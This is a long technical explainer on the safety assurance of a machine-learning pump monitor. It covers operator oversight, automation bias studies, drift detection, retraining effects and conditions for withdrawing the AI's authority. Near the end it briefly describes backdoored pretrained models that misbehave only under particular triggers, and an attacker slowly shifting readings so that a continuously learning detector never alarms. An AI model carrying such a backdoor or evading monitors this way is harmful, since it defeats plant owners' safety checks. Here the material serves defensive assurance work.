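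### Whether a supervising operator makes the system safe

Owners sometimes claim that a system is safe because an operator supervises it. The claim depends on four premises:

1. The operator notices that something is wrong.
2. The operator understands the situation well enough to choose the right response.
3. Enough time remains to carry out that response before harm occurs.
4. The operator has the controls, the skill and the authority to carry it out.

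The operator prevents the harm if and only if all four conditions hold. Adelard makes a similar point about safety drivers in autonomous cars, who must both recognise that the car is driving unsafely and intervene early enough to stop it or avoid a collision.

The owner can test the third premise by comparing the time an operator needs to respond with the time available. Suppose the monitor makes a needless changeover, the standby pump stops and the cooled equipment overheats four minutes later. An operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to work out what has happened and one to restart the first pump, which is a minute too long. Only the low-flow trip can prevent this accident, so an assurance case should give the operator no credit for preventing it.

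The power to veto the changeover beforehand does not help if the monitor waits only one minute for an objection, because the operator needs four minutes to notice the announcement and diagnose the pump. The short window came from the software design. A developing bearing fault leaves three days to act, so the owner could easily extend the window to an hour.

An average response time within the limit is not enough. If operators' response times are normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 minutes and a standard deviation of one minute, they will exceed a four-minute limit about 31 per cent of the time. The owner should time them on a night shift with other alarms sounding, because an exercise on a quiet afternoon would underestimate their response times.

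Operators can sometimes respond to an error without diagnosing it. Adelard distinguishes *controlling* an error, which means stopping it from doing more harm, from explaining and correcting it. If the control room has a button that shuts down the cooled equipment, the operator can press it as soon as the flow alarm sounds and investigate afterwards. Noticing the alarm and pressing the button might then take 90 seconds.

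Even so, the chance that all four premises hold can be much lower than the chance for each. If each holds nine times in ten when the earlier ones have held, the operator succeeds in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of cases. This is far less reliable than a trip that works 99 times in 100, but adding the operator to the trip would reduce the 0.002 unprotected events a year calculated earlier to about 0.0007, or one in roughly 1,450 years. This assumes that the operator can still see the danger when the trip has failed. If both depend on the same flow sensor, the operator sees a normal reading and the benefit disappears.

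With a missed bearing fault, by contrast, the operator has days to respond and knows how to switch pumps, but the first premise fails because nothing prompts them to look.

Critics of this kind of supervision argue that the operator is there mainly to take the blame. Adelard reports that organisations often include a person as a "liability sink", who has to resolve problems that the AI does not explain and that may be hard to identify. The criticism is correct for the five-minute response, because removing that operator from the risk calculation would not change the result. After an accident, however, an investigator would find a named person who had failed to intervene.

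It does not apply to every form of oversight. For example, an engineer who compares a year's missed faults with the limit has time to think and can have the monitor withdrawn. The owner can tell whether it applies by checking how much the calculated risk would rise without the person.

### Vigilance and over-reliance

Psychologists recognised that people supervise automation poorly long before machine learning reached industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who automate to remove human error often introduce errors of their own. As *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises her argument, automation also weakens operators' skills through disuse and leaves them to monitor passively, which people do badly. Operators then have to take over in the most difficult conditions, without the practice they would have gained in easier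 ones.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together later studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention. An operator with several tasks checks less often on the one that seems to run without help. This is a sensible use of limited attention until the monitor fails, so telling operators to "stay vigilant" is unlikely to prevent it, but giving them fewer competing tasks might.

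Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice from the system. At the pump, failing to investigate a worn bearing because the system raised no alarm would be an error of omission, and approving a needless changeover that it recommended would be an error of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

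In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied AI support in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants, in two groups, dealt with three upsets lasting 15 to 18 minutes each. Only one group had an AI system that detected deviations and recommended procedures and control settings.

The group with AI support reacted and recovered faster, kept closer to the prescribed settings, faced fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the plant ended up in nearly the same condition in both groups, and the unaided group scored higher for overall performance. When many alarms arrived together, participants with AI support struggled to recover the plant and follow the recommendations precisely. Eye tracking also showed that they concentrated more on the AI's suggestion than on the written procedure.

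The paper's abstract reports that AI support increased situational awareness, but its results section reports lower awareness. The paper also defines overall performance in two ways, first by recovery time and then by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. Its two groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48 people, not the 47 it reports. The finding that responses were faster is easier to accept than any conclusion about awareness.

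Other results are more favourable. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system for nuclear procedures reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a design better suited to isolating the effect of AI. They divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first had basic alarms and paper procedures, the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI support as well. Comparing the third and fourth groups therefore shows what AI adds to alarm filtering and on-screen procedures, which an owner could buy without AI.

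In the hardest scenario, a fault in the cooling system set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a field operator was assumed to need to repair the fault. The team also looked for measures in ordinary plant logs, such as reaction times and the number of screens opened, that could predict whether an operator would succeed. Owners could collect this data without making operators wear eye trackers.

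The people in these experiments knew that an upset was coming within minutes. The pump's operators may wait months for a fault, so the owner can learn more from the results about how people handle an alarm than about how well they stay alert until one sounds.

The participants' inexperience may also have affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When specialists worked on realistic versions of their own tasks, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Experienced operators may therefore resist bad advice better than students. But a silent monitor gives an operator no advice to examine.

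According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), studies also disagree about time pressure, with some finding that people under pressure relied more on automation and others finding that they relied on it less. The owner therefore has to test operators under the conditions in their own control room.

### One hundred monitors and one operator

A site may have far more than one pump. Suppose it installs 100 monitors that only announce faults, each with the false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent used earlier:

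100 monitors × 1,440 decisions a day × 0.001 = 144 false notices a day

The operator receives an average of one alarm every ten minutes from the pump monitors alone. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems, treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, and one every five minutes as manageable. The pump monitors would therefore reach the first limit without counting any alarms from boilers, compressors or tanks.

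If each notice takes five minutes to check, the operators spend 12 hours a day on false notices. Even if notices arrive independently, there is a 39 per cent chance that another will arrive during those five minutes. As with the single pump, only about one notice in 264 is genuine, so an operator who ignored them all would almost always be right but would miss every fault the monitors had caught.

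Researchers call this kind of neglect *disuse*, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. Disuse is the opposite of over-reliance, but the same person can show both by dismissing notices out of habit and assuming that a pump without a notice is healthy.

The owner can reduce the number of alarms by showing each run of repeated alarms as a single notice, which would cut 144 a day to about 14 if false alarms persist as in the earlier example. Changing to the middle threshold, with ten false alarms per million decisions, would produce between one and two a day but miss more faults. The display can also log successful changeovers that need no response instead of sounding an alarm for each.

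Average notice rates don't show the worst periods. If one cold morning sets off 30 monitors within ten minutes, the operator receives 30 notices in that time. EEMUA 191 gives about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as the most an operator should have to manage. Grouping the notices by likely cause would help, because the operator could then handle "30 pumps affected, water temperature below range" as a single problem.

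### What a sample can reveal

Sample review avoids the rush because nobody has to respond within minutes. Its weakness is that a small sample can easily miss a rare error. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the cases that a system has cleared are wrong, and reviewers check n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

A sample of 100 cases has a 39 per cent chance of including an error, so it will more likely contain none even though the system is making errors. Reviewers need 598 cases to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

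| Cases checked | Chance of including an error | Error rate still plausible if none found (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 78% | 1.0% |
| 598 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.3% |

The figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only four in five, they need to review 748 cases for the same 95 per cent chance of finding an error. Reviewers who can see that the system has cleared a case may be inclined to agree with it, so they should record their own judgement before they see the system's. Psychologists call this kind of measure *cognitive forcing*, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance.

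A review can measure the error rate without removing many errors. Suppose a system that inspects weld films clears 1,000 a month, about five of them wrongly, and reviewers check 100 of the 1,000. In six months they check 600 films and have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. By then the system has wrongly cleared about 30 films. The reviewers have found about three of these, and the other 27 welds may be in service. The owner has to decide in advance what to do if reviewers find a single error, such as checking every film cleared since the last satisfactory review.

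Reviewers can find more errors by choosing cases close to the threshold, but they can't estimate the overall error rate from that sample. It would also miss defects that the model confidently scored low. The owner could have reviewers check a random sample to measure performance and a selected one to look for weaknesses.

The value of sample review also depends on whether errors would come to light without it. A missed pump fault becomes obvious within days, when the flow falls and the trip acts, but a weld defect may stay hidden for years. Random checks on ONR's cleared radiographs can therefore find errors that nobody would otherwise notice. For the pump, an engineer's time is better spent comparing the maintenance record with the monitor's log after each fault than reviewing hundreds of minutes of healthy operation.

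### Handing over control

When the monitor loses a sensor or an operator overrides it, control has to pass from one to the other. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that a plant should adopt high levels of automation only if this transfer carries an acceptable risk. They identified several ways for it to go wrong:

- The system asks for help too late, or does not ask at all.
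- The operator takes over without understanding the state of the plant.
- The system stops watching before the operator has finished taking over.
- The operator starts the transfer but does not complete it.
- The operator returns control while the condition that required the takeover is still present.

In 2010, staff at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American nuclear plant, did not fully switch a control rod from automatic to manual control, according to Mascherona and colleagues. As a result, reactor power and coolant pressure rose too high within about 40 seconds. A weakness in the transfer can therefore be dangerous even when the automatic and manual controls both work.

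A safer handover at the pump might take four steps. The monitor sends a handover request that shows what it can no longer do and how long the plant can wait. An operator acknowledges the request and checks the flow and the state of both pumps. The operator then takes control, and the software confirms on the screen that it will send no more changeover commands. The monitor keeps collecting and recording data until that confirmation. If nobody acknowledges the request in time, the plant follows a fixed rule, such as calling a second person or shutting down the cooled equipment.

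If the flow has already stopped, the operator still has only four minutes to do all this. Mascherona and colleagues give the transfer so much weight because they assume that people will remain involved at every practical level of nuclear automation. The transfer matters less if the plant can reach a safe state without it, as with the low-flow trip, which acts without anyone first being briefed on the situation.

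### What the display and the explanation should provide

An operator who has to intervene needs to know the state of the plant and the state of the monitor. For the pump, the display should show at least:

- whether the monitor is running and within its operating envelope;
- the flow, pressure and vibration, with their recent trends, alongside the model's score;
- whether the standby pump is available;
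- the action that the monitor proposes or has taken, and the time left to cancel it;
- any recent change to the pump, the sensors or the software.

The flow reading should come from a sensor that the monitor does not use, so that one fault cannot mislead both the monitor and the person checking it. Adelard also recommends logs that let users investigate past results, and a way to return to a trusted state when the system may be wrong.

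ONR advises showing levels of uncertainty to support the right level of trust. A raw confidence value is not a probability, so the pump's display could instead show what technicians found after similar notices, such as "a fault after three of the last 40".

Adelard considers current AI technologies unable to give a meaningful explanation of why they produced an output, although some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow. Adelard thinks an explanation is appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it. A fluent but wrong explanation of a bearing fault could lead an operator to approve an unnecessary changeover.

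Experiments on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI have had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, a technician at the pump can use a hand-held thermometer to check the explanation "Bearing temperature has risen 12 °C since Tuesday", but has no way to check a chart of the model's internal weights.

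### Keeping operators able to take over

Suppose five shift teams operate the pump. Without the monitor, they handle two faults a year between them, so each team handles one every two and a half years on average. Once the monitor handles 19 faults in 20, the teams together face one every ten years, and each team faces one every 50 years on average, which is too rare for any operator to stay skilled through experience.

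ONR expects safety cases to cover how relying more on AI will affect people's skills and their awareness of the plant, both soon after installation and over the long term. It considers this especially important if people keep the final decision, or if losing the AI could affect safety because a person would then have to act. The second condition applies to the pump once the owner has cut the inspection rounds.

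Training therefore has to cover both the pump and the monitor. ONR suggests that operators should understand how the AI works at a basic level, its intended scope, its limits and how it can fail. Adelard adds that operators need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Pump operators could practise on a simulator with the monitor switched off, including on faults that the monitor is known to miss. They could also run the real pumps by hand for one shift a month, provided the trip stayed in service.

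Practice does not show whether operators still check the monitor's output on an ordinary day. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which organisers deliberately introduce errors that look like the AI's own. Operators who check the output against other data should report these errors, and those who fail to report obvious ones may be relying on the system too much. If several people make the same mistake, the organisation may need to change a procedure, for instance by adding a checklist.

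Organisers could replay a recorded fault in the pump's bearing on a training display while the monitor's screen showed the pump as healthy. By the earlier arithmetic, operators would have to spot 29 such errors in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 90 per cent of them. Drilling each of the five teams every two months would provide 30 tests a year. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the organisers thought to plant, and operators who expected a drill might be more alert than usual.

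### Who is accountable

ONR accepts that the company running a nuclear site may pass some governance work to suppliers, but the company remains legally accountable. Its contracts therefore have to give its own staff access to the suppliers' evidence.

Several people in the company make decisions that affect the control room. An engineer approves the threshold, a manager sets shift staffing levels, and somebody decides whether to act on a bad sample review. Adelard advises documenting roles and responsibilities for specific tasks, and distinguishes legal and moral responsibility for an event from having helped cause it.

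The distinction matters if an operator on the site with 100 pumps dismisses the one genuine notice among 264. The dismissal helped cause the missed fault, but the engineer who approved the threshold and the manager who assigned one person to 144 false notices a day could have foreseen it and had months to act.

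## Keeping the assurance valid in service

The owner's tests show how the monitor performed with the pump, sensors and software in place at the time. Five years later, contractors may have rebuilt the pump, the vibration sensor may have aged and the supplier may have issued three updates. *Continued validity* is the claim that a system which met its requirements at the start still meets them. It was the last of the three claims in ONR's mock assurance cases. The owner needs fresh evidence of continued validity for as long as the monitor can switch pumps.

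### How the evidence goes out of date

| What changes | Example at the pump | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A hot summer brings warmer water than any in the training data | The tests did not cover these conditions |
| Plant | Technicians fit a new type of bearing, which vibrates less as it wears | The recorded bearing faults no longer resemble the next one |
| Sensors | The flow sensor gradually begins to read 4 per cent too high | The same flow now gives the model different numbers |
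| Model | The supplier retrains it or moves the threshold | The test results belong to a different model |
| Use | The owner cancels the inspection rounds | A missed fault does more harm than the assurance case assumed |

*Drift* is a change over time in the plant, its sensors or its inputs that makes the training data less representative. It can make a model perform worse even if the model has not changed and the plant stays within its operating envelope. Adelard explains that a trained model usually works best in the conditions that were most common in its training data. Suppose the pump monitor misses 2 per cent of faults at high flow and 20 per cent at low flow, and faults are equally likely at both. If the plant runs at low flow 10 per cent of the time, the monitor misses 3.8 per cent of faults overall. If production changes and the plant runs at low flow 60 per cent of the time, the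 monitor misses 12.8 per cent, although every reading is still within its permitted range.

Developers can make a model less sensitive to such shifts by training it on a wider range of conditions, but Adelard warns that this may make the model less accurate in normal conditions.

*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) distinguishes *data drift*, in which the inputs change, from *concept drift*, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. Warmer water causes data drift, while the new bearing causes concept drift because a vibration level that used to indicate a healthy pump now indicates a worn one. Readings from healthy running may look the same as before, so staff may not notice the change until a bearing fails.

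### Why missed faults go uncounted

The *feedback problem* is that false alarms enter the records promptly, while missed detections enter only if something else reveals them. Technicians dismantle the pump after every changeover, so the owner learns whether the changeover was necessary, but they don't dismantle it when the system detects nothing.

If the monitor misses a fault in the pump, staff usually notice it when the low-flow trip acts, but they may blame the wrong cause. A technician who replaces a worn bearing at a scheduled service may never learn that the monitor missed the wear.

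Suppose drift raises the share of faults that get past the monitor from 10 to 50 per cent. With two faults a year:

- Expected missed faults before the drift: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year. The chance of a year without one is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent.
- Expected missed faults after the drift: 2 × 0.5 = 1 a year. The chance of a year without one is e^(−1), or 37 per cent.

A year without a missed fault is only about twice as likely with the good monitor as with the bad one, so it provides little reassurance. The owner would need three such years to rule out the higher rate at 95 per cent confidence. If the rate had risen, the equipment would lose its protection five times as often as the owner's target allows during that time.

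The feedback problem can also lead engineers to make the monitor worse. In the earlier comparison, raising the threshold from middle to high cut needless changeovers from five a year to one every two years, an improvement managers would see within months. It also raised the share of missed faults from one in 20 to one in two, which could take years to become apparent.

Retraining can then build the error into the next model if developers label every silent period as healthy.

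### Comparing current readings with the training data

Software usually checks for drift by comparing a recent batch of readings with the training data. It raises an alarm if the difference between the two distributions exceeds a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes how a lower threshold shortens the *detection delay*, the time from the start of the drift to the alarm, but causes more false alarms.

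Frequent comparisons produce many false alarms. If the owner checks five readings once a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the expected total is about 18 a year (5 × 365 × 0.01). The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of readings, reduces this to about four but makes each check less sensitive. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found this trade-off in simulated 30-day monitoring of machine-learning software. One popular measure, the population stability index, also gave frequent false alarms when batches contained fewer than about 200 samples.

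Other detectors look for a rise in the model's errors, the approach evaluated in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026). They can work only if somebody finds out whether the model's decisions were right. In one test in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), detection took a median of 119 steps after a sudden 20-point fall in the share of negative cases that the model classified correctly. The pump would produce 119 healthy minutes in two hours but take about 60 years to produce 119 faults.

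The same study found that when the thresholds were set on shuffled data, between 68 and 99 per cent of runs on two real data streams in their original order raised a false alarm. This was partly because records close together in time were related, as records from neighbouring minutes are at the pump. Setting the thresholds on data in their original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the errors that the researchers had introduced.

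*What Changed?* (2026) tested whether several well-known drift detectors could be tuned to raise no false alarms on unchanging synthetic data. DDM and EDDM could not at any setting tried. Page–Hinkley could, but then missed every drift in one set of tests, and ADWIN missed 60 per cent of them. A newer method designed for continuous checking raised no false alarms but took 20 per cent longer to detect drift. The detectors that monitor errors also raised alarms when the inputs had shifted but the relationship between inputs and correct answers had not. An owner who retrained in response would have replaced the model unnecessarily.

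Published detection delays can be misleading too. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that its measure of average delay covers only the drifts that a detector finds. On this measure, a detector that finds only one drift in ten, after one day, looks better than a detector that finds all ten, each after five days.

Most of these figures come from synthetic or general-purpose data. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) used data from a real sodium test facility as well as a simulated chemical process, but it studied disturbances that imitate an attack, not gradual drift. It compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On the simulator, the classical methods detected six of the seven disturbances every time at the second of four levels of severity. On the real facility, detection rates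 fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst. The pump's owner should therefore be cautious about any detection rate or delay that a supplier has measured only on a simulator.

*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds do not suit industrial data, because the statistics vary too much even during healthy operation. Its method compares successive batches with a baseline and learns how large a difference is normal. This should reduce false alarms, but if the plant deteriorates slowly, the method may come to treat the deterioration as normal.

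*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends treating a drift alarm as a trigger for validation, which then determines whether the model needs to change. The alarm alone does not establish that the model has become inadequate. The paper also notes that some monitoring schemes assume operation can pause during the investigation. The pump has to keep running, so the owner must decide beforehand whether the monitor keeps its authority to act in the meantime.

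Engineers also have to find the cause of a change in the readings. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) describes three possible causes in systems such as pumping stations. If the flow reading falls, the flow itself may have fallen, the sensor may be faulty, or the software between the sensor and the monitor may have lost or repeated values. A wrong diagnosis could send a technician to a working sensor or lead staff to discard a real warning.

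### Looking for the faults that the monitor misses

A *proof test* is a periodic test that reveals hidden failures in protective equipment. Engineers can proof-test the monitor by replaying recorded fault signals. If the model is static, a simple replay checks only whether the software and its settings still work. To check for drift, engineers have to add each fault's signature to current readings and see whether the model still detects it.

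The monitor recognised all 20 of the owner's recorded faults before it went into service. If it now missed half of such faults, and the misses were independent, it would have only about a one-in-a-million chance (0.5²⁰) of recognising all 20 again. Replaying these recordings for an afternoon can therefore reveal a problem that could take years to appear in the fault records.

The replay bypasses the sensors and tests the system only on past faults, so it would not reveal a problem with the new type of bearing. The recordings also become much less useful as a test if developers retrain the system on them. Engineers have to block the changeover command during the test, and if they forget to unblock it, the protection they were testing will stay disabled. Owners have little established practice to follow. The 2023 pilot by ONR and the Environment Agency identified a possible gap in good practice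 for examining, maintaining, inspecting and testing AI systems.

Another remedy is to run a second method alongside the monitor and investigate whenever they disagree. The 2023 pilot suggests a static model, a simple benchmark or a different kind of AI. For the pump, a fixed vibration alarm would do. If the alarm finds ten real faults and the monitor caught six of them, the best estimate is that the monitor catches 60 per cent of the faults the alarm can find. The comparison does not measure how many faults both miss. If a pump has two faults a year and the alarm catches 70 per cent of them, it would take about seven years to find ten. A site with 100 such pumps would have 140 a year to compare.

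Planned inspections address the feedback problem because they examine the pump after a period without alarms. However, a monthly inspection has only the 13 per cent chance calculated earlier of finding a four-day fault in time. If the monitor misses one such fault a year, inspections would catch one about every seven and a half years. Reviewing a sample of weld films serves the same purpose, and the films still show the evidence when the reviewer looks.

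The pilot also suggests watching for unintended effects on the plant, such as an AI-controlled process producing more radioactive waste than expected. At the pump, the owner can count how often the low-flow trip acts. This count does not depend on the monitor's own records, but it rises only after the monitor has failed to prevent a problem.

### Why retraining can change every output

Retraining the model with more examples, the obvious response when one of these checks finds a weakness, can create new errors. A small invented model shows why. It takes vibration and pressure loss, both measured as deviations from normal, multiplies each by its own *weight*, and adds the results to get a score. The monitor switches pumps if the score exceeds 1.

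| Condition | Vibration | Pressure loss | Old score (weights 0.5 and 0.2) | New score (weights 0.4 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal leak | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.85, missed | 1.10, caught |
| Healthy pump under heavy load | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.86, correctly silent | 0.94, correctly silent |
| Worn bearing | 2.2 | 0 | 1.10, caught | 0.88, missed |

The old model misses the seal leak, so retraining raises the weight on pressure loss. That change alone would give the healthy pump a score of 1.04 and cause a needless changeover, so retraining also lowers the weight on vibration. As a result, the model no longer detects a worn bearing, a fault unrelated to the original error.

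An engineer could spot this in a model with two weights, but a neural network may have thousands or millions, each of which can affect many outputs. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effects of such a change, and notes that even reordering the training data can significantly affect the model.

### How much to test again after a change

*Revalidation* means repeating some or all of the assurance work after a change. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and that owners need a way to assess each change in proportion to its effects on inputs, data quality, the model and later safety functions. Adelard takes a stricter view of training, where any change to the data, algorithm or process is likely to require complete revalidation of the model. The two positions fit together if the owner asks four questions:

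1. Are the model's weights and threshold exactly the same? If not, all the tests of the model have to start again.
2. Does the same condition of the pump still produce the same inputs? If not, the old test data may no longer apply.
3. Does the same output still lead to the same action, as quickly as before? If not, the changeover equipment and guards need new tests.
4. Does the plant still rely on the monitor for the same purpose, with the same backup? If not, the hazard analysis needs revision.

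Replacing a vibration sensor does not change the model but may change its inputs. Technicians could mount the old and new sensors side by side for two weeks and compare their readings. If the new one reads 3 per cent higher, engineers can raise the vibration values in old recordings of faults and healthy periods by 3 per cent, then run them through the unchanged model to check whether the monitor still meets its limits. If the new sensor measures a different range of frequencies, no simple correction will convert the old recordings, and the owner needs new data.

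After a software update that leaves the model's weights unchanged, engineers can run stored readings through the old and new versions and compare the scores. Because the model is static, any difference needs an explanation. Possible explanations mentioned in the 2023 pilot are changes in timing and in *quantisation*, the size of the steps in which digital equipment records a reading. Coarser steps could, for example, make a slowly changing pressure look frozen. Engineers also have to repeat the tests of the guards and the control-room alarm, because the update may have affected them even if every score is identical.

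A retrained model needs the full set of tests, including the 59 faults of each kind. Waiting another three years to measure needless changeovers would make regular retraining impossible. The owner can shorten the wait by running the new model on recorded readings from the past three years, provided the developers did not use them for training. The old model can stay in control while the new one runs in shadow. The owner should also keep a copy of the old model in case the new one performs poorly.

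Moving an unchanged model to another plant can require almost as much work as retraining it. The software tests may carry over, but the new plant may need a different threshold, as the hospitals did for the same sepsis model. ONR expects general lessons from the first use to speed up the fresh assessment, but by less if the new plant depends more heavily on the AI. According to the 2023 pilot, tests in the supplier's factory may be unsuitable because performance can depend on local conditions such as lighting and temperature. The owner may have to test the system on site instead.

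Before buying the monitor, the owner should estimate the cost of keeping its assurance valid. Adelard suggests that keeping an AI system's justification up to date may be feasible only where the owner expects very few changes.

### Models that keep learning

Adelard points out that test results apply only to the version of the model tested. If a model learns continuously to keep up with drift and changes every day, a test with 177 faults provides evidence only for a version that the plant stops using the next day.

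The model may also learn to accept a fault. Suppose an anomaly detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 2 units above its estimate of normal. Each day, it moves the estimate 10 per cent of the way towards the latest reading. A seal leak then begins to raise the reading by 0.1 units a day. The estimate follows, and the gap between them approaches a limit:

largest gap = daily rise ÷ share of the gap closed each day = 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 unit

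The gap never reaches 2 units, so the detector raises no alarm however large the leak becomes. A static detector would raise one after 20 days. An attacker able to alter the readings slowly enough could exploit the same weakness.

The 2023 pilot recommended locking down AI algorithms and controlling any modifications. Its participants thought a continuously learning system might serve as an aid with no safety role, but was unlikely to be justifiable for safe operation. They also noted that such systems may conflict with current guidance on two nuclear licence conditions, one covering plant modifications and the other operating instructions. Adelard would limit continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the model might do in future. Developers can still use new data by retraining a copy offline and testing it before release, so the owner decides on each change separately.

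### Records, suppliers and tampering

To investigate a missed fault, engineers need to know what the monitor received and which version was running. The log should therefore record the readings, score, output, threshold and software version for every minute, including those when nothing happened. Storing ten eight-byte numbers a minute takes only about 42 megabytes a year.

Configuration records show how each version of the model was produced. Adelard says they should cover everything that may affect the model's behaviour, including the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. Published accounts seem to disagree on whether the ENEOS column used the same model throughout its years of operation, and these records would settle the question.

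The owner's contract with the supplier has to cover changes as well as access to evidence. ONR wants arrangements with suppliers to support secure and traceable updates where a change could invalidate earlier claims. For the pump, the contract could require the supplier to announce every change in advance, get the owner's approval before installing it, and keep the previous version available. It could also require the supplier to report errors that other customers have found in the same model.

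ONR treats the security of these supplies as a duty that continues after purchase. Owners have to investigate their suppliers and keep track of where all third-party data, models and supporting software came from. One reason is that many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained. Adelard warns that such a model could contain a *backdoor*, accidental or malicious, which makes it behave wrongly only in particular circumstances. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reproduce those circumstances.

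A digital signature lets the monitor reject a model file altered after the supplier signed it, but does not reveal whether the training data was corrupted beforehand. The threshold should have the same protection, because raising it could disable the monitor without changing the model. The monitor's update system must not be able to change the low-flow trip, so that one tampered update cannot disable both the monitor and the trip.

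### Giving and withdrawing authority

The 2023 pilot recommends introducing AI in phases that take account of its authority, the importance of its task and how much it continues to learn. The pump monitor could begin with shadow running and then give advice. Next, it could switch pumps while technicians continued their full inspection rounds. The owner could later reduce the rounds if experience supported it.

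Reducing the rounds also removes some of the evidence about missed faults. On a site with 100 pumps, the owner could keep full rounds on ten pumps chosen at random each year. These pumps would develop about 20 faults a year. If the rounds found half of them, the owner would have ten faults to compare with the monitor's record. The owner of a single pump cannot make this comparison, and so has a reason to reduce the rounds more slowly.

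The owner also has to decide in advance what would end the monitor's authority to act. After an incident, production managers have an incentive to explain the evidence away. The triggers for the pump might be:

| Trigger | Reason | When authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| The low-flow trip is out of service or fails a test | The assurance case depends on the trip | Immediately |
| The model, threshold or software differs from the approved version | No test results apply to it | Immediately |
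| The monitor misses two faults in two years | The chance is 6 per cent if it misses one fault in ten, and 59 per cent if it misses half | The same day |
| It fails to recognise a fault in the replay test that it recognised before | The background readings or the software have changed | The same day, until engineers find the cause |
| It makes four needless changeovers in a year | The chance is 2 per cent if it meets its limit of one a year on average | Within a week |
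| Engineers cannot explain a drift alarm | The training data may no longer represent the plant | After seven days |

Software can apply the first two triggers automatically. The 2023 pilot similarly recommends that separate monitoring equipment be able to put an AI component into a known safe state, so that people have enough time to make an informed decision. The remaining triggers need an engineer with the authority to act on them and a deputy to cover holidays.

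When the monitor's authority to act is withdrawn, it goes back to giving advice, or just to logging if engineers no longer trust its readings. Operators then decide when to change pumps, and technicians resume their full rounds on the same day. The plant therefore has to keep enough trained people for those rounds, even in years when the monitor works well. The monitor regains its authority only after engineers have found the cause of the problem, repeated the affected tests and recorded who approved its return.
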